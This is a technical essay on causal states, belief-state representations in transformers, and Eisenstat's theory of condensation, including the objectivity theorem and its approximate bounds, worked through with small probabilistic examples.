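A statistic is any function of the data. A statistic $T(X)$ is sufficient for predicting $Y$ if it keeps all the information the data $X$ contain about $Y$, so that $I(T(X);Y)=I(X;Y)$. A sufficient statistic is minimal if it is a function of every other sufficient statistic. For a coin of unknown bias, the full list of past flips is sufficient for predicting later ones, but it is not minimal. The number of heads in a fixed number of flips is both sufficient and minimal.

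A learner's best strategy needs only a sufficient statistic, however its errors are scored. *Prediction Processes; Markovian (and Conceivably Causal) Representations of Stochastic Processes* cites this result as a theorem of Blackwell and Girshick.

Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999), in *Computational Mechanics*, take the whole past of a sequence as the data and its whole future as the thing to predict. Following a 1989 paper by Crutchfield and Young, they treat two pasts as equivalent if both give the same distribution over futures:

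$$\text{past}\sim\text{past}'\iff P(\text{future}\mid\text{past})=P(\text{future}\mid\text{past}').$$

The resulting classes of pasts are the causal states. Shalizi and Crutchfield use "causal" only to mean that one kind of event regularly follows another.

A causal state must predict more than the next symbol. The chance that the unknown coin lands heads is 1/2 both before any flips and after one head and one tail. But the chance that the next two flips are both heads is 1/3 in the first case and 3/10 in the second.

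Researchers in several fields arrived at closely related constructions. Shalizi (2006) lists versions from the philosophy of explanation (Salmon, 1971), probability theory (Knight, 1975) and reinforcement learning (Littman, Sutton and Singh, 2002), among others.

### Why every equally good summary determines the causal state

Suppose Bob can predict the future from his summary $R$ of the past as well as anyone could from the whole past. Shalizi and Crutchfield prove that $R$ determines the causal state $S$.

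1. Each value of $R$ stands for a set of pasts. Bob's prediction at that value is the average of the predictions for those pasts, weighted by their probabilities.
2. Suppose one value covers pasts from two causal states. Those pasts give different distributions over futures of some length, and Bob averages them.
3. The entropy of an average of different distributions is higher than the average of their entropies. Bob is therefore more uncertain about the future than someone who knows the causal state, which contradicts the assumption that he predicts as well as possible.
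4. So each value of $R$ covers pasts from only one causal state, apart from pasts with a total probability of zero. Anyone who knows $R$ can look up $S$.

Causal states are therefore minimal sufficient statistics, and no equally predictive summary has lower entropy. If Bob's summary has the same finite entropy as $S$, the identity

$$H(R\mid S)=H(R)-H(S)+H(S\mid R)$$

gives $H(R\mid S)=0$, because the first two terms on the right cancel and the last is zero. The two summaries then differ only in their labels.

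*Models of Discrete-Time Stochastic Processes and Associated Complexity Measures* (Löhr, 2010) extends the result to learners that use randomness when summarising the past. Their summaries still determine the causal state with probability 1.

The theorem doesn't show whether real learners will discard what they don't need. It also assumes that the learner knows every probability exactly, that the statistics of the sequence don't change over time, and that the past is infinitely long. Löhr shows how much the last assumption can matter. Suppose someone picks one of two biased coins at random and flips it forever. A learner with an infinite past can tell which coin it is, so there are two causal states and one bit to remember. After only $n$ flips, a learner has to remember the number of heads, whose entropy grows roughly as the logarithm of $n$.

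### The golden mean process

The golden mean process is a random sequence of 0s and 1s that never contains two 0s in a row. After a 1, the next symbol is 0 or 1 with equal probability. After a 0, the next symbol is always 1. (The number of permitted sequences grows by a factor of about 1.618, the golden ratio, with each extra symbol.)

These rules look back only one symbol, so all pasts that end in the same symbol have the same distribution over futures. Pasts that end in different symbols don't, because another 0 can follow a 1 but not a 0. There are therefore exactly two causal states:

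| Causal state | Pasts | Next symbol is 1 | Next symbol is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | End in 1 | Probability 1/2, stay in A | Probability 1/2, move to B |
| B | End in 0 | Probability 1, move to A | Impossible |

In the long run, the sequence enters B as often as it leaves, so $P(A)/2=P(B)$. This gives probabilities of 2/3 for A and 1/3 for B, and an entropy of 0.918 bits.

If Bob remembers the last two symbols, he has three equally likely states (11, 01 and 10), with an entropy of 1.585 bits. He predicts no better than Alice, who remembers only the last symbol, and merging 11 with 01 turns his states into hers. If he remembered nothing, he would always give 0 a probability of 1/3, and his uncertainty about each symbol would be 0.918 bits, compared with Alice's average of 0.667 bits.

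The past and future are independent given the causal state, and no smaller function of the past has this property. But the causal state isn't usually a natural latent, because it can't always be determined from the future alone. In the golden mean process, for example, someone who sees only the future has 0.667 bits of uncertainty about the present state.

### Learners that only have to generate

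A program that only has to generate sequences with the right statistics doesn't need to compute its state from the past. It can draw a random number, store it in a hidden state and use that state to choose later symbols. The hidden state then contains information about the future that the past symbols don't contain, and the uniqueness theorem no longer applies.

In a sequence of 0s and 1s where each symbol differs from the one before with probability 3/4, the causal state is the last symbol, which takes 1 bit to store. In *Prediction and Generation of Binary Markov Processes*, Ruebeck, James and colleagues (2017) worked out the smallest generators for all binary sequences in which only the last symbol matters. This sequence has two smallest generators, and they differ in structure.

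Alice's generator has two states, fixed and loose. The fixed state always emits 1, and the loose state emits 0 with probability 3/4 and 1 with probability 1/4. After a 1, the generator goes to the loose state. After a 0, it goes to the fixed state with probability 2/3 and to the loose state with probability 1/3. The chance of a 1 after a 0 is therefore $2/3+1/3\times1/4=3/4$, as required. The generator spends two thirds of its time in the loose state, so the entropy of its state is only 0.918 bits.

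Bob's generator is Alice's with 0 and 1 swapped, and produces sequences with exactly the same statistics. After a 1, Alice's generator is always in its loose state, while Bob's may be in either state. After a 0, it is the other way round. Neither hidden state is a function of the other, even though both learners have found the smallest possible generator.

Generating a process can also take much less memory than predicting it. In one of Löhr's examples, a machine has a lively mode and a quiet mode. In the lively mode it emits 0 or 1 with equal probability, and a 1 sends it into the quiet mode. In the quiet mode it always emits 1, and after each symbol it returns to the lively mode with a small probability, say 1%. The entropy of the machine's mode is then 0.14 bits. An observer who sees a 0 knows the machine is in the lively mode, but after a run of 1s the observer can only estimate the mode,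 and the estimate is different for every length of run. There are therefore infinitely many causal states, and their entropy is at least 6.7 bits.

Private randomness makes such savings possible. Löhr's *Properties of the Statistical Complexity Functional and Partially Deterministic HMMs* (2009) considers generators in which the current hidden state and the emitted symbol together determine the next hidden state. The hidden state of such a generator adds nothing to what the past already reveals about the future. Löhr proves that, when there are countably many possible symbols, no generator of this kind is smaller than the one built from causal states.

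Two learners that only generate data may therefore have different hidden states, even if both are as small as possible. There is also no general method for finding the smallest generator.

A learner that has to continue a given sequence can sometimes use a model smaller than the causal states. *Non-sufficient Memories That Are Sufficient for Prediction* (Löhr and Ay, 2009) proposes a weaker notion of prediction that allows this. The learner draws one hidden state at random, using the probabilities that the past implies, and runs its generator from there. This gives a correct sample of the future, but only once. If the last symbol was 0 and Alice drew the fixed state, every continuation from that state would begin with 1, when a quarter should begin with 0. To produce many correct continuations, she has to keep the probabilities of both hidden states, and Löhr shows that such probabilities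 always determine the causal state.

Standard language models are predictors in this sense. Everything a transformer computes before choosing a token is a function of the text so far, and the chosen token then becomes part of that text. The model's internal state therefore depends on no random choices except those recorded in the text.

### Beliefs about hidden states in transformers

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, tested whether transformers learn these probabilities. They generated training data with hidden Markov models, which are generators like Alice's that move randomly between hidden states and emit a symbol at each move. An ideal observer who knows the generator but sees only the symbols has a belief state $\eta$, a list of the probabilities of the hidden states. On seeing a symbol $x$, the observer updates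 it to

$$\eta'=\frac{\eta\,T^{(x)}}{\eta\,T^{(x)}\mathbf 1},$$

where $T^{(x)}_{ij}$ is the probability of moving from state $i$ to state $j$ while emitting $x$, and the denominator makes the new probabilities add up to one.

For example, one generator repeats a 0, a 1 and a random bit. At first, the observer gives each of the three positions a probability of 1/3. A 1 is twice as likely to be the fixed 1 as the random bit, so after seeing a 1, the observer gives a probability of 2/3 to the random bit coming next and 1/3 to the fixed 0.

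The main experiment used a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states and three symbols. Each belief about the three states is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty, and the beliefs that Mess3 sequences can produce form a fractal. Shai and colleagues trained a transformer to predict the next symbol, then recorded its activations $a$, the 64 numbers at each position after the final layer. They used linear regression to find the matrix $W$ and vector $c$ for which $Wa+c$ came closest to the correct beliefs.

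The fitted points reproduced the fractal, and the errors fell as training went on. A regression fitted to 20% of the data worked about as well on the other 80%. When the team shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the regression put every point near the centre of the triangle, so the fractal was not an artefact of the fitting.

The Mess3 result could also arise if the network represented only its predictions for the next symbol, because beliefs that are far apart in that process also give clearly different predictions. A stronger test uses a process that emits two random bits and then a third that indicates whether they differ. This process has 36 belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next symbol. Distances between the network's representations of these beliefs closely matched the distances between the true beliefs ($R^2=0.95$), and matched the distances between next-symbol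 predictions much less well ($R^2=0.31$). This is good evidence that the network encoded information about the more distant future. The full pattern appeared only when the activations of all the layers were combined, since the last layer can discard distinctions that don't affect the next symbol. Comparing only the last layers of two networks could therefore miss much of what they have in common.

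A causal state depends only on the sequence, while a belief state also depends on the generator used to describe it. Two pasts that lead to the same belief also give the same distribution over futures, so the belief determines the causal state. The causal state does not always determine the belief. For instance, if the generator has two hidden states that behave identically, moving probability from one to the other changes the belief but not the distribution over futures.

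Beliefs also have positions and distances, which causal states lack because they are only labels. These positions and distances depend only partly on the generator. Suppose two generators of the same process have no superfluous hidden states, meaning that different beliefs always imply different futures. Because the probability of any future is a linear function of the belief, their belief patterns then differ only by a linear map and a shift. The regression allows for any such change, so a good fit can't show that a network uses the three hidden states of Mess3 rather than those of another such generator.

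### Other architectures and independent parts

According to *Beliefs in feedback* (2026), the 2024 experiments and 2025 studies by Riechers and colleagues and by Piotrowski and colleagues show that recurrent networks represent beliefs linearly, as transformers do. Recurrent networks read a sequence one symbol at a time and update a running memory. If two networks represent beliefs linearly for the same process, the parts of their activations that encode those beliefs are linearly related, whatever their architectures. This is encouraging evidence of convergence, but it comes from artificial processes whose hidden states the researchers chose, and nobody knows a generator for real text.

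Other studies cover processes with several parts. Ten independent processes with three hidden states each have 59,049 combinations of hidden states, and a general belief about them needs almost as many numbers. If the beliefs about the ten processes remain independent, 20 numbers are enough. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) argues that this saving puts extreme pressure on large language models to split their model of the world into parts. *Beliefs in feedback* finds factored representations in transformers trained on processes that influence each other, such as two interacting agents. In its experiments, the belief about each process could also be steered individually by replacing it with a different belief.

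### A unique whole without unique parts

These networks found parts in processes that researchers had built from parts. The uniqueness theorem applies only to the causal state as a whole and does not determine how to divide it into parts.

Two learners can agree on the causal state and still split it into different latents, as with Alice's three bits and Bob's three parities. Suppose a sequence cycles through spring, summer, autumn and winter forever, so the causal state is the current season. Alice describes the season with two yes-or-no latents: whether it is in the spring-summer half of the year, and whether it is mild (spring or autumn). Bob also uses mildness, but his other latent is whether the season is in the summer-autumn half, which is independent of Alice's first latent.

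Sometimes the way the parts change over time can determine how to divide the state. Suppose the state consists of two bits that flip independently at each step, one with probability 0.1 and the other with probability 0.3. A learner could replace the second bit with a record of whether the two bits differ, and the causal states would be the same. But the new pair wouldn't flip independently, so a preference for parts that change independently would favour the original bits. This preference doesn't help with the seasons, because two yes-or-no latents can't go through a cycle of four if each changes independently of the other. Learners who agree on the whole summary still need another criterion for dividing it, and condensation is an attempt to provide one.

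## Condensation: scoring how a model organises its information

Alice's and Bob's descriptions of the season are equally accurate and equally short. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation, presented in a 2025 paper, compares such descriptions by how much of the stored information someone has to read to answer a particular question.

Making a description as short as possible can make it harder to divide into parts. Abram Demski's *Condensation and relevance* (2026) illustrates this with a record of the weather. If half of all days are sunny, a quarter cloudy and a quarter rainy, we can write 0 for sun, 10 for cloud and 11 for rain. No code is shorter on average, and each day has its own symbol. But if the three kinds of weather are equally common, this code averages 1.67 digits per day, and we can do better by coding several days together. Five days have 243 possible records, which fit into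 the 256 strings of eight digits, at 1.6 digits per day. Longer blocks approach the entropy of 1.585 bits per day. But anyone who wants to know Wednesday's weather then has to decode the whole block.

The shortest computer program that prints the data can have the same drawback. In *Condensation* (2025), his review of Eisenstat's paper, Demski argues that such a program could just as well be an incomprehensible mess as the elegant scientific theory people sometimes imagine, because only its length counts.

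### Notebooks and tags

Demski explains Eisenstat's alternative by describing an information desk. The manager knows every question guests may ask and keeps the answers in notebooks, each tagged with the questions it helps to answer. Guests ask all their questions at once, and a clerk fetches every notebook tagged with at least one of those questions. The aim is to minimise the amount of text the clerk fetches. Storage space and the clerk's thinking don't count.

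Suppose fluid mechanics and population dynamics each take 100 pages to explain, and both also need the same 50 pages on differential equations. If the manager copies those 50 pages into both notebooks, a guest who asks about both subjects receives 300 pages. If the manager puts them in a separate notebook with both tags, the same guest receives 250. A guest who asks about only one of the subjects receives 150 pages either way. If the manager also tagged the separate notebook with cooking, every guest who asked about cooking would receive 50 irrelevant pages. The best arrangement therefore keeps shared material separate and tags it with exactly the subjects that use it.

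### Two scores

In the probabilistic version of the theory, the questions are the givens $X_1,\dots,X_n$ and the notebooks are latents. Each nonempty set $B$ of givens has one latent $Y_B$, and $B is called the latent's scope. Three givens therefore have seven latents, though a model can leave most of them empty by making them constant. The only requirement is that each given $X_i$ is a function of the latents whose scope contains it.

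The latents don't have to be functions of the givens. Demski interprets this as allowing a learner to form new concepts that it could not have defined using its old ones. For a series of flips of one coin, the latent with every flip in its scope would be the coin's bias, and each flip would also have a latent with only that flip in its scope, which would record how it landed. If everyone already knew the bias, it would not vary and no latent would need to contain it.

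Let $A$ be a set of questions that someone asks together. The simple score adds up the entropies of all the latents whose scope includes at least one of these questions:

$$\text{simple}(A)=\sum_{B\cap A\neq\varnothing}H(Y_B).$$

The conditioned score counts each latent given the latents of strictly larger scope, meaning those whose scope contains all of $B$ and something more:

$$\text{cond}(A)=\sum_{B\cap A\neq\varnothing}H\big(Y_B\,\big|\,\{Y_C: C\supsetneq B\}\big).$$

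A clerk who fetches $Y_B$ always fetches these wider latents too, because their tags include all of $Y_B$'s tags. The manager can therefore write the narrower notebook for a reader who already has the wider ones, so the conditioned score is never higher than the simple score.

Neither score can be lower than $H(X_A)$, the joint entropy of the answers. Let $Y_{\text{read}}$ be all the latents that the clerk fetches. They determine the answers, so their joint entropy is at least $H(X_A)$. We can calculate that joint entropy by listing the latents with larger scopes first and adding the entropy of each one given everything before it. The conditioned score takes each latent given only some of what comes before it, so its total is at least as large:

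$$H(X_A)\le H(Y_{\text{read}})\le\text{cond}(A).$$

A latent variable model is a perfect condensation if $\text{cond}(A)=H(X_A)$ for every set of questions $A$.

### Three words and a topic

Suppose a fair coin chooses a topic, either animals or tools. Three more fair coins then each choose a word, which is "cat" or "dog" if the topic is animals and "hammer" or "saw" if it is tools. One word has an entropy of 2 bits. Two words together have 3 bits rather than 4, because they share the topic, and all three have 4 bits.

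A learner could put everything in one file whose scope is all three words, or store each word separately. It could also file the topic under all three words and store one private bit for each word, which records whether it is the first or second word for that topic. Finally, it could misfile the topic under words 2 and 3 only. Word 1 then needs its own copy of the topic, since the learner must be able to recover it from latents with word 1 in their scope. The conditioned scores, in bits, are:

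| Question | Entropy | One file | Separate words | Topic under all three | Topic under 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Words 1 and 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Words 2 and 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| All three | 4 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

Filing the topic under all three words gives a perfect condensation. Only the bottom row matters for compression, and the single file does equally well there.

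The two scores differ if the learner files the topic under all three words and stores each complete word instead of just its private bit. The simple score for word 1 is then 3 bits, because the topic counts twice. The conditioned score is still 2 bits, because the complete word adds only 1 bit for someone who already knows the topic.

### When a perfect score is possible

The conditioned score can exceed the entropy for two reasons. Since the latents that the clerk reads determine the answers, we can split the excess into

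$$\text{cond}(A)-H(X_A)=\big[\text{cond}(A)-H(Y_{\text{read}})\big]+H(Y_{\text{read}}\mid X_A).$$

The part in square brackets comes from any dependence between latents that the latents of larger scope don't explain. The last term is the uncertainty about the latents that remains once we know the answers. Neither part can be negative, so both must be zero for every set of questions. Eisenstat's paper shows that this happens exactly when the model meets two conditions:

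1. Each latent is a function of any single given in its scope.
2. Latents depend on one another only through larger scopes. Given the latents of strictly larger scope, $Y_B$ is independent of every other latent whose scope does not lie inside $B$.

The model with the topic under all three words satisfies both conditions. The word "cat" alone is enough to determine that the topic is animals, and the private bits are independent of one another and of the topic.

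For the pair of shoes from the warehouse, we can file the size under both shoes and each shoe's remaining details under that shoe alone. The first condition then requires the size to be redundant, and the second requires it to mediate. Any exact natural latent gives a perfect condensation in this way. Condensation also allows several shared latents with nested or overlapping scopes. For example, Eisenstat suggests in *Research directions in condensation* that a model of a visual scene could have a large-scope latent for a tree's approximate position and orientation, and smaller-scope latents for its branches.

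The example of rainy mornings and afternoons has no exact natural latent, so it has no perfect condensation either. If the two halves of the day are stored separately, answering a question about both requires reading more information than necessary, and if the morning's weather is filed under both halves, so does answering a question about the afternoon alone.

### Two bits and their exclusive-or

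The seasons are an example where the dependence is exact but a perfect condensation is still impossible. Suppose we ask whether the season is spring or summer, whether it is mild (spring or autumn), and whether it is summer or autumn. If all four seasons are equally likely, each answer is a fair bit. Any two of the answers are independent, but together they determine the third, which is their exclusive-or (yes when exactly one of them is yes).

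In a perfect condensation, a latent shared by two or more questions would be a function of each of their answers alone. Any two answers are independent, so a constant mediates between them. By Wentworth and Lorell's theorem, anything that each of the two answers determines is then a function of that constant, so every shared latent must be constant. The three remaining latents would be independent and each would determine one answer, so all three answers would be independent. But the third answer depends on the other two, so there is no perfect condensation.

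Demski traces such failures to the fact that interaction information can be negative. For three variables, this is the information that two of them share minus the information they share once the third is known. The answers about the season have an interaction information of $0-1=-1$ bit. To see how this affects the scores, take the conditioned scores for the three single questions, subtract those for the three pairs, and add the score for all three questions. Everything cancels except the contribution of the latent with all three givens in its scope. In a perfect condensation, the scores equal the entropies, so this contribution is

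$$H(X_1)+H(X_2)+H(X_3)-H(X_1,X_2)-H(X_1,X_3)-H(X_2,X_3)+H(X_1,X_2,X_3).$$

For the three words, the sum is $6-9+4=1$ bit, which is the topic. For the seasons, it is $3-6+2=-1$ bit. No latent can contain a negative amount of information, so the seasons have no perfect condensation. Similar sums determine how much information each latent contains in a perfect condensation, so two learners with perfect condensations must have the same amount of information at every scope. The objectivity theorem concerns whether the content also matches.

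Other obstacles besides negative interaction information can rule out a perfect condensation. The corresponding sum for the rain is positive, but a perfect condensation is still impossible because there is no exact natural latent.

The same sum also gives the minimum by which the seasons fall short of a perfect condensation. The excess bits for the three single questions and for the question about all three must add up to at least one. A learner that stores the three answers separately uses this extra bit when someone asks all three questions. Another learner could file the first answer under questions 1 and 3 and the second under questions 2 and 3, and work out the third answer from these. It uses the extra bit only when someone asks the third question alone. Which arrangement is better depends on how often people ask each set of questions. A perfect condensation avoids this trade-off because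 it uses the fewest possible bits for every set of questions at once.

Condensation can also favour one division of the season over another, but only once someone has chosen the questions. In this example, Alice's latents are the first two answers, and Bob's are the second and third. If people ask only the first two questions, Alice's latents form a perfect condensation, while Bob must combine both of his to answer the first question. If people ask only the second and third questions, Bob's latents form a perfect condensation and Alice's do not.

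### When one observation is not enough

Few real latents can be worked out from a single observation. Suppose a coin lands heads either 90% or 10% of the time, with both types equally likely. If we file the coin's type under all the flips and record each flip under its own scope, the excess bits for a question equal the uncertainty about the type that remains after seeing the answers. One flip leaves 0.47 bits and three flips leave 0.14. If each given is a batch of three flips, no question has more than 0.14 excess bits. Grouping the observables helps here, as it does with natural latents.

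In *Research directions in condensation*, Eisenstat gives an example where grouping is harder, a large collection of dice with different unknown biases. Each given is the sum of one roll of each of two dice, and the latents are the dice's biases. A single sum reveals little about either die, but many sums involving the same die can reveal its bias fairly precisely. For such cases, Eisenstat defines *almost perfect condensation*. Among other changes, it requires only that a latent be nearly determined by a large enough number of the givens in its scope, instead of by any one of them.

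Eisenstat remarks that, unlike the scores, this looser standard has no clear relation to compression. One direction of the relation follows from how the excess splits. If the excess is small for every question, little uncertainty about the latents remains once we know the answers, and little dependence between latents is left for larger scopes to explain. The converse fails for questions about only a few givens. Answering a question about one sum still requires reading everything the model stores about the biases of both dice, which may be much more information than the sum contains.

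### Computing costs and the retrieval rule

Demski points out that condensation ignores how much computation it takes to find an answer. If the answer to a question is a pair of large prime numbers, a notebook that gives only their product has the same score as one that lists the primes, because each determines the other. A real learner might never manage to factor the product. Demski still considers it progress to account for retrieval at all, since most theories of compression ignore how anyone uses the information. This is a fair defence, but a good score still does not guarantee that a learner, or anyone studying it, can use its latents.

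He also finds the retrieval rule artificial, since a real library doesn't send readers every book with a relevant tag. The most general notebook might instead contain instructions for deciding which other notebooks to fetch, and these might contain further instructions. But this freedom makes the problem trivial. The manager could write a separate notebook for every possible set of questions, containing only the compressed answers. For the three words, that would take seven notebooks containing 19 bits in total, and every guest would read as few bits as possible. Twenty words would take over a million notebooks, none of which would keep the topic separate.

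To fix this, Demski proposes penalising storage as well as retrieval. Penalising only storage would lead the manager to compress everything together, while penalising only retrieval would lead the manager to compress each answer separately. Demski hopes that some balance between the two would reward useful abstractions, but he has not developed such a theory.

The choice of rule matters less for perfect condensations, because they minimise both storage and retrieval. They store $H(X_1,\dots,X_n)$ bits in total, the least that any lossless scheme can store on average, and retrieve $H(X_A)$ bits for each set of questions, the least that any retrieval rule could achieve. For the three words, filing the topic separately takes 4 bits of storage instead of 19. Storage and retrieval conflict when no perfect condensation exists, which is probably the case for most real data.

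The theory also depends on people asking several questions at once. If every guest asked about only one word, storing the words separately would be perfect, and a learner would gain nothing by identifying the topic. As the table shows, one book per question is perfect only for single questions, because a guest who asks about two words would have to read the topic twice. A commenter on Demski's review had objected that this arrangement is always perfect.

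Demski notes that one could treat a request for the capitals of France and Germany as a single, more complex question. If the manager wrote a special notebook for each such request, the theory would again give no reason to separate shared material. It is still plausible to assume that many learners face several questions at once, because describing a scene or planning a journey usually requires many related facts. The assumption is less plausible for a system that performs only one narrow task.

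The theory also provides no method for finding a good condensation. The number of possible scopes roughly doubles with each additional given, so checking them all soon becomes impractical, although one researcher has applied the score to features from GPT-2 by restricting the problem to short passages. Demski thinks the best way to test the theory is to work through more examples and see whether the best-scoring latents are the ones people find meaningful. Eisenstat's paper does this for some cases, but too few to show how well the theory fits ordinary concepts.

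### The algorithmic version

The probabilistic version needs a probability distribution over possible data, which a learner with a single picture or book may not have. Algorithmic condensation deals with particular data instead, and replaces entropy with the length of strings of 0s and 1s. The latents are also strings, and one of them is a program with instructions for using the rest. This program can include background knowledge that never varies, which would have zero entropy in the probabilistic version.

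*A way to think about Condensation in the algorithmic setting* sketches how this could work. A main program has access to a list of other strings, and together they must produce every observation in the data, labelled with its location. To score a set of observations, we delete as many strings as possible while the program still produces that set correctly, then add up the lengths of the remaining strings. The program may output the other observations incorrectly, since making it omit them would require extra instructions.

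A model of a picture showing two red squares on a black background would ideally have one string for the general idea of a red square, one for each particular square, one for the background colour, and a main program to combine them. Producing a single red pixel requires the main program, the general string and the string for that pixel's square, which is a lot of information for one pixel. But the same three strings produce every pixel in the square, so the score for the whole square should be close to the best possible. All the strings together should also give a nearly optimal description of the whole picture. As with the coin, the model scores well only on questions that cover enough observations to justify the concepts it uses.

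A learner could cheat this scheme by adding an extra bit to some of the strings so that their lengths or positions in the list carry hidden information. The sketch therefore counts the data needed to manage the list, such as the length of each string, as part of the main program.

Condensation has a more serious problem with observations that contain less than one bit of information. If 70% of the digits in a random binary string are 1s, each digit has an entropy of 0.88 bits, so good compression would reduce 1,000 digits to about 881. But if each digit has its own latent, each latent must be at least one digit long, so the total is at least 1,000 and recording the 70% figure doesn't shorten it. The learner can compress the digits by combining them into groups, but then anyone who asks about one digit has to read the whole group. Demski points out that the problem remains even if a coin lands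 heads 99.999% of the time.

Demski suggests letting different symbols count as different numbers of bits. A symbol with probability $p$ would count as $-\log_2p$ bits, and the probabilities would have to add up to one, so a learner could not give every symbol a low bit count. In the string with 70% 1s, a 1 would then count as 0.51 bits and a 0 as 1.74, for an average of 0.88 bits per digit. Each digit could keep its own latent, and the learner would have a reason to record the 70% figure.

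Eisenstat has a similar approach, which *A way to think about Condensation in the algorithmic setting* describes as possibly unfinished. In it, the most general latent would assign probabilities to the contents of the others, and the score would use those probabilities instead of the strings' lengths. This is cleaner in theory but makes examples harder to work through. Scoring by length is still useful because most interesting concepts contain much more than one bit, so rounding each string up to a whole number of digits makes little difference.

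## The objectivity theorem: how far two good condensations must agree

Two learners with perfect condensations of the same givens store the same amount of information at every scope. Eisenstat's objectivity theorem shows that the content matches too, though not latent by latent. In its exact form (Theorem 5.15 in his paper, though the numbering differs between versions), it compares bundles. The bundle at scope $B$ contains the latent with that scope and every latent whose scope includes all of $B$:

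$$Y_{\supseteq B}=\{Y_C: C\supseteq B\}.$$

If $Y$ and $Z$ are both perfect condensations of the same givens, then for every $B$

$$H(Y_{\supseteq B}\mid Z_{\supseteq B})=H(Z_{\supseteq B}\mid Y_{\supseteq B})=0.$$

In the example of three words sharing a topic, the bundle at scope $\{1,2,3\}$ is the topic alone, because no scope is larger. Any other perfect condensation must therefore have a latent that equals the topic up to relabeling. The bundle at scope $\{1\}$ contains the topic and the private bit for word 1, and these two have to match only as a pair.

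### Why single latents need not match

Suppose Alice's private bit records whether a word is the first or second on its topic's list, so "cat" and "hammer" are first and "dog" and "saw" are second. Bob's private bit groups "cat" with "saw" and "dog" with "hammer". Either bit identifies the word if we know the topic, so both models are perfect condensations. But if we know only that Alice's bit is "first", the word is equally likely to be "cat" or "hammer", which Bob puts in different groups. Her bit alone therefore gives no information about his, although each determines the other once we know the topic.

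The same thing can happen with more ordinary concepts. Suppose houses cluster in villages, and villages cluster in valleys. Alice records each village's position on a map, while Bob records its distance and direction from the centre of its valley. They need to know where the valley is to translate one village's latent into the other's format, but then the translation is simple. In general, the latents at scope $B$ in two perfect condensations determine each other given the latents of strictly larger scope.

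Demski's review *Condensation* says the theorem shows that people who condense the data well can translate between their conceptual schemes. This is right as long as they translate whole bundles. A single latent taken from one model without its context may correspond to nothing in another model.

The theorem also doesn't divide the information within a scope, because a condensation has only one latent per scope. The 2026 article *elementary condensation* illustrates this with an experiment on GPT-2. Each prompt listed five words from a pool of 50 and then repeated the first, so the information shared by positions 1 and 6 was the identity of that word. A sparse autoencoder described it with features for individual words, such as "the first word is gym". Principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation, gave coarser features that were each active for about a fifth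 of the pool. With four yes-or-no features from each method, the coarser ones conveyed more about the word and scored better. But a complete set of either kind would determine the word, so both sets would count as the same latent in a condensation.

That experiment compared scores and did not test the objectivity theorem. The article suggests testing the theorem by training two sparse autoencoders with different seeds and checking whether their bundles match.

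### How the proof works

The proof uses the theorem that a mediator determines every redundant latent. Take the bundle at scope $\{1,2,3\}$ in Alice's model.

1. In a perfect condensation, each latent is a function of any given in its scope. Alice's bundle is therefore a function of $X_1$ alone, of $X_2$ alone and of $X_3$ alone.
2. Bob's latents with 1 in their scope determine $X_1$, and those with 2 in their scope determine $X_2$. Each of these two lists therefore determines Alice's bundle.
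3. Some latents are on both lists, and given those, the lists are independent. The latents on both lists therefore mediate between the two lists, so they determine Alice's bundle.
4. Repeat step 3 with these latents and the list for given 3. The only latents in common are those whose scopes contain 1, 2 and 3, which make up Bob's bundle.

Exchanging Alice and Bob proves the other direction.

### The approximate theorem

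Theorem 6.8 extends this argument to imperfect condensations by adding up the errors. It also lets us replace the single givens in the proof with larger sets of questions, $A_1,\dots,A_q$. Let $U_j$ be the set of scopes that include at least one question in $A_j$, so that $Z_{U_j}$ contains the latents Bob would read to answer $A_j$. Let $W_j=U_1\cap\dots\cap U_j$, so that $Z_{W_j}$ contains the latents he would read for every one of the first $j$ sets. Then

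$$H(Y_{\supseteq B}\mid Z_{W_q})\le\sum_{j=1}^{q}H(Y_{\supseteq B}\mid X_{A_j})+\sum_{j=2}^{q}I\big(Z_{W_{j-1}};Z_{U_j}\,\big|\,Z_{W_j}\big).$$

The first sum contains the reconstruction errors, which measure how uncertain we remain about Alice's bundle after learning the answers to each set of questions. The second sum measures the dependence between Bob's lists that their shared latents don't explain.

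This bound includes only Alice's reconstruction errors and Bob's dependence errors. Wentworth and Lorell's guarantee has the same asymmetry, since it depends on Alice's redundancy and Bob's mediation. Bob's latents may contain extra information that cannot be recovered from the givens, and Alice's bundle will still be nearly a function of Bob's latents. For the translation to work in both directions, both models need small errors of both kinds.

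The conditioned scores limit both kinds of error, because the gap between the score and the entropy splits into a dependence part and a reconstruction part. We can write the dependence part as a divergence:

$$\text{cond}(A)-H(X_A)=D_{KL}\Big(P(y_{\text{read}})\,\Big\|\prod_{B\cap A\ne\varnothing}P(y_B\mid y_{\supsetneq B})\Big)+H(Y_{\text{read}}\mid X_A).$$

The divergence compares the actual distribution of the latents the clerk reads with a distribution in which each latent depends only on the latents of larger scope. Neither part of the gap can be negative, so both are small when the gap is small.

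Suppose the gap is at most $g$ bits for every set of questions in both models. If we use one question set for each given in $B$, as in the exact proof, the latents that remain on Bob's side are exactly his bundle at $B$. There are $|B|$ reconstruction errors and $|B|-1$ dependence errors, so the bound is $(2|B|-1)g$. With a gap of 0.05 bits, the bound is 0.95 bits for a scope of ten givens. For a scope of 1,000 givens, it is about 100 bits, which is too large to be useful for most concepts.

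### Choosing better questions

Larger question sets can give a much better bound. Consider nine flips of the coin that lands heads either 90% or 10% of the time. Alice's shared latent is the coin's type. Bob also has one latent with all nine flips in its scope and a private latent for each flip. His private latents are independent given the shared one.

If each question set is a single flip, each set leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the type. Over nine flips this adds up to 4.2 bits, more than the one bit the type contains. If we use the first five flips as one set and the last four as the other, the reconstruction errors are 0.04 and 0.08 bits. Bob's shared latent is the only one he reads for both sets, so it determines the type to within 0.12 bits.

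Overlapping sets do better still. Let the sets be flips 1 to 6, flips 4 to 9, and flips 1 to 3 with 7 to 9. Every flip is missing from one of the sets, so again only Bob's shared latent remains. Each set of six leaves 0.025 bits of uncertainty, so the total is about 0.07 bits.

The right choice of question sets depends on Bob's scopes, because a latent is excluded only if some set avoids its scope entirely. If Bob also had a latent for flips 1 to 5, all three overlapping sets would include at least one of those flips, so he would still need that latent. Splitting the flips into the first five and the last four would still exclude it.

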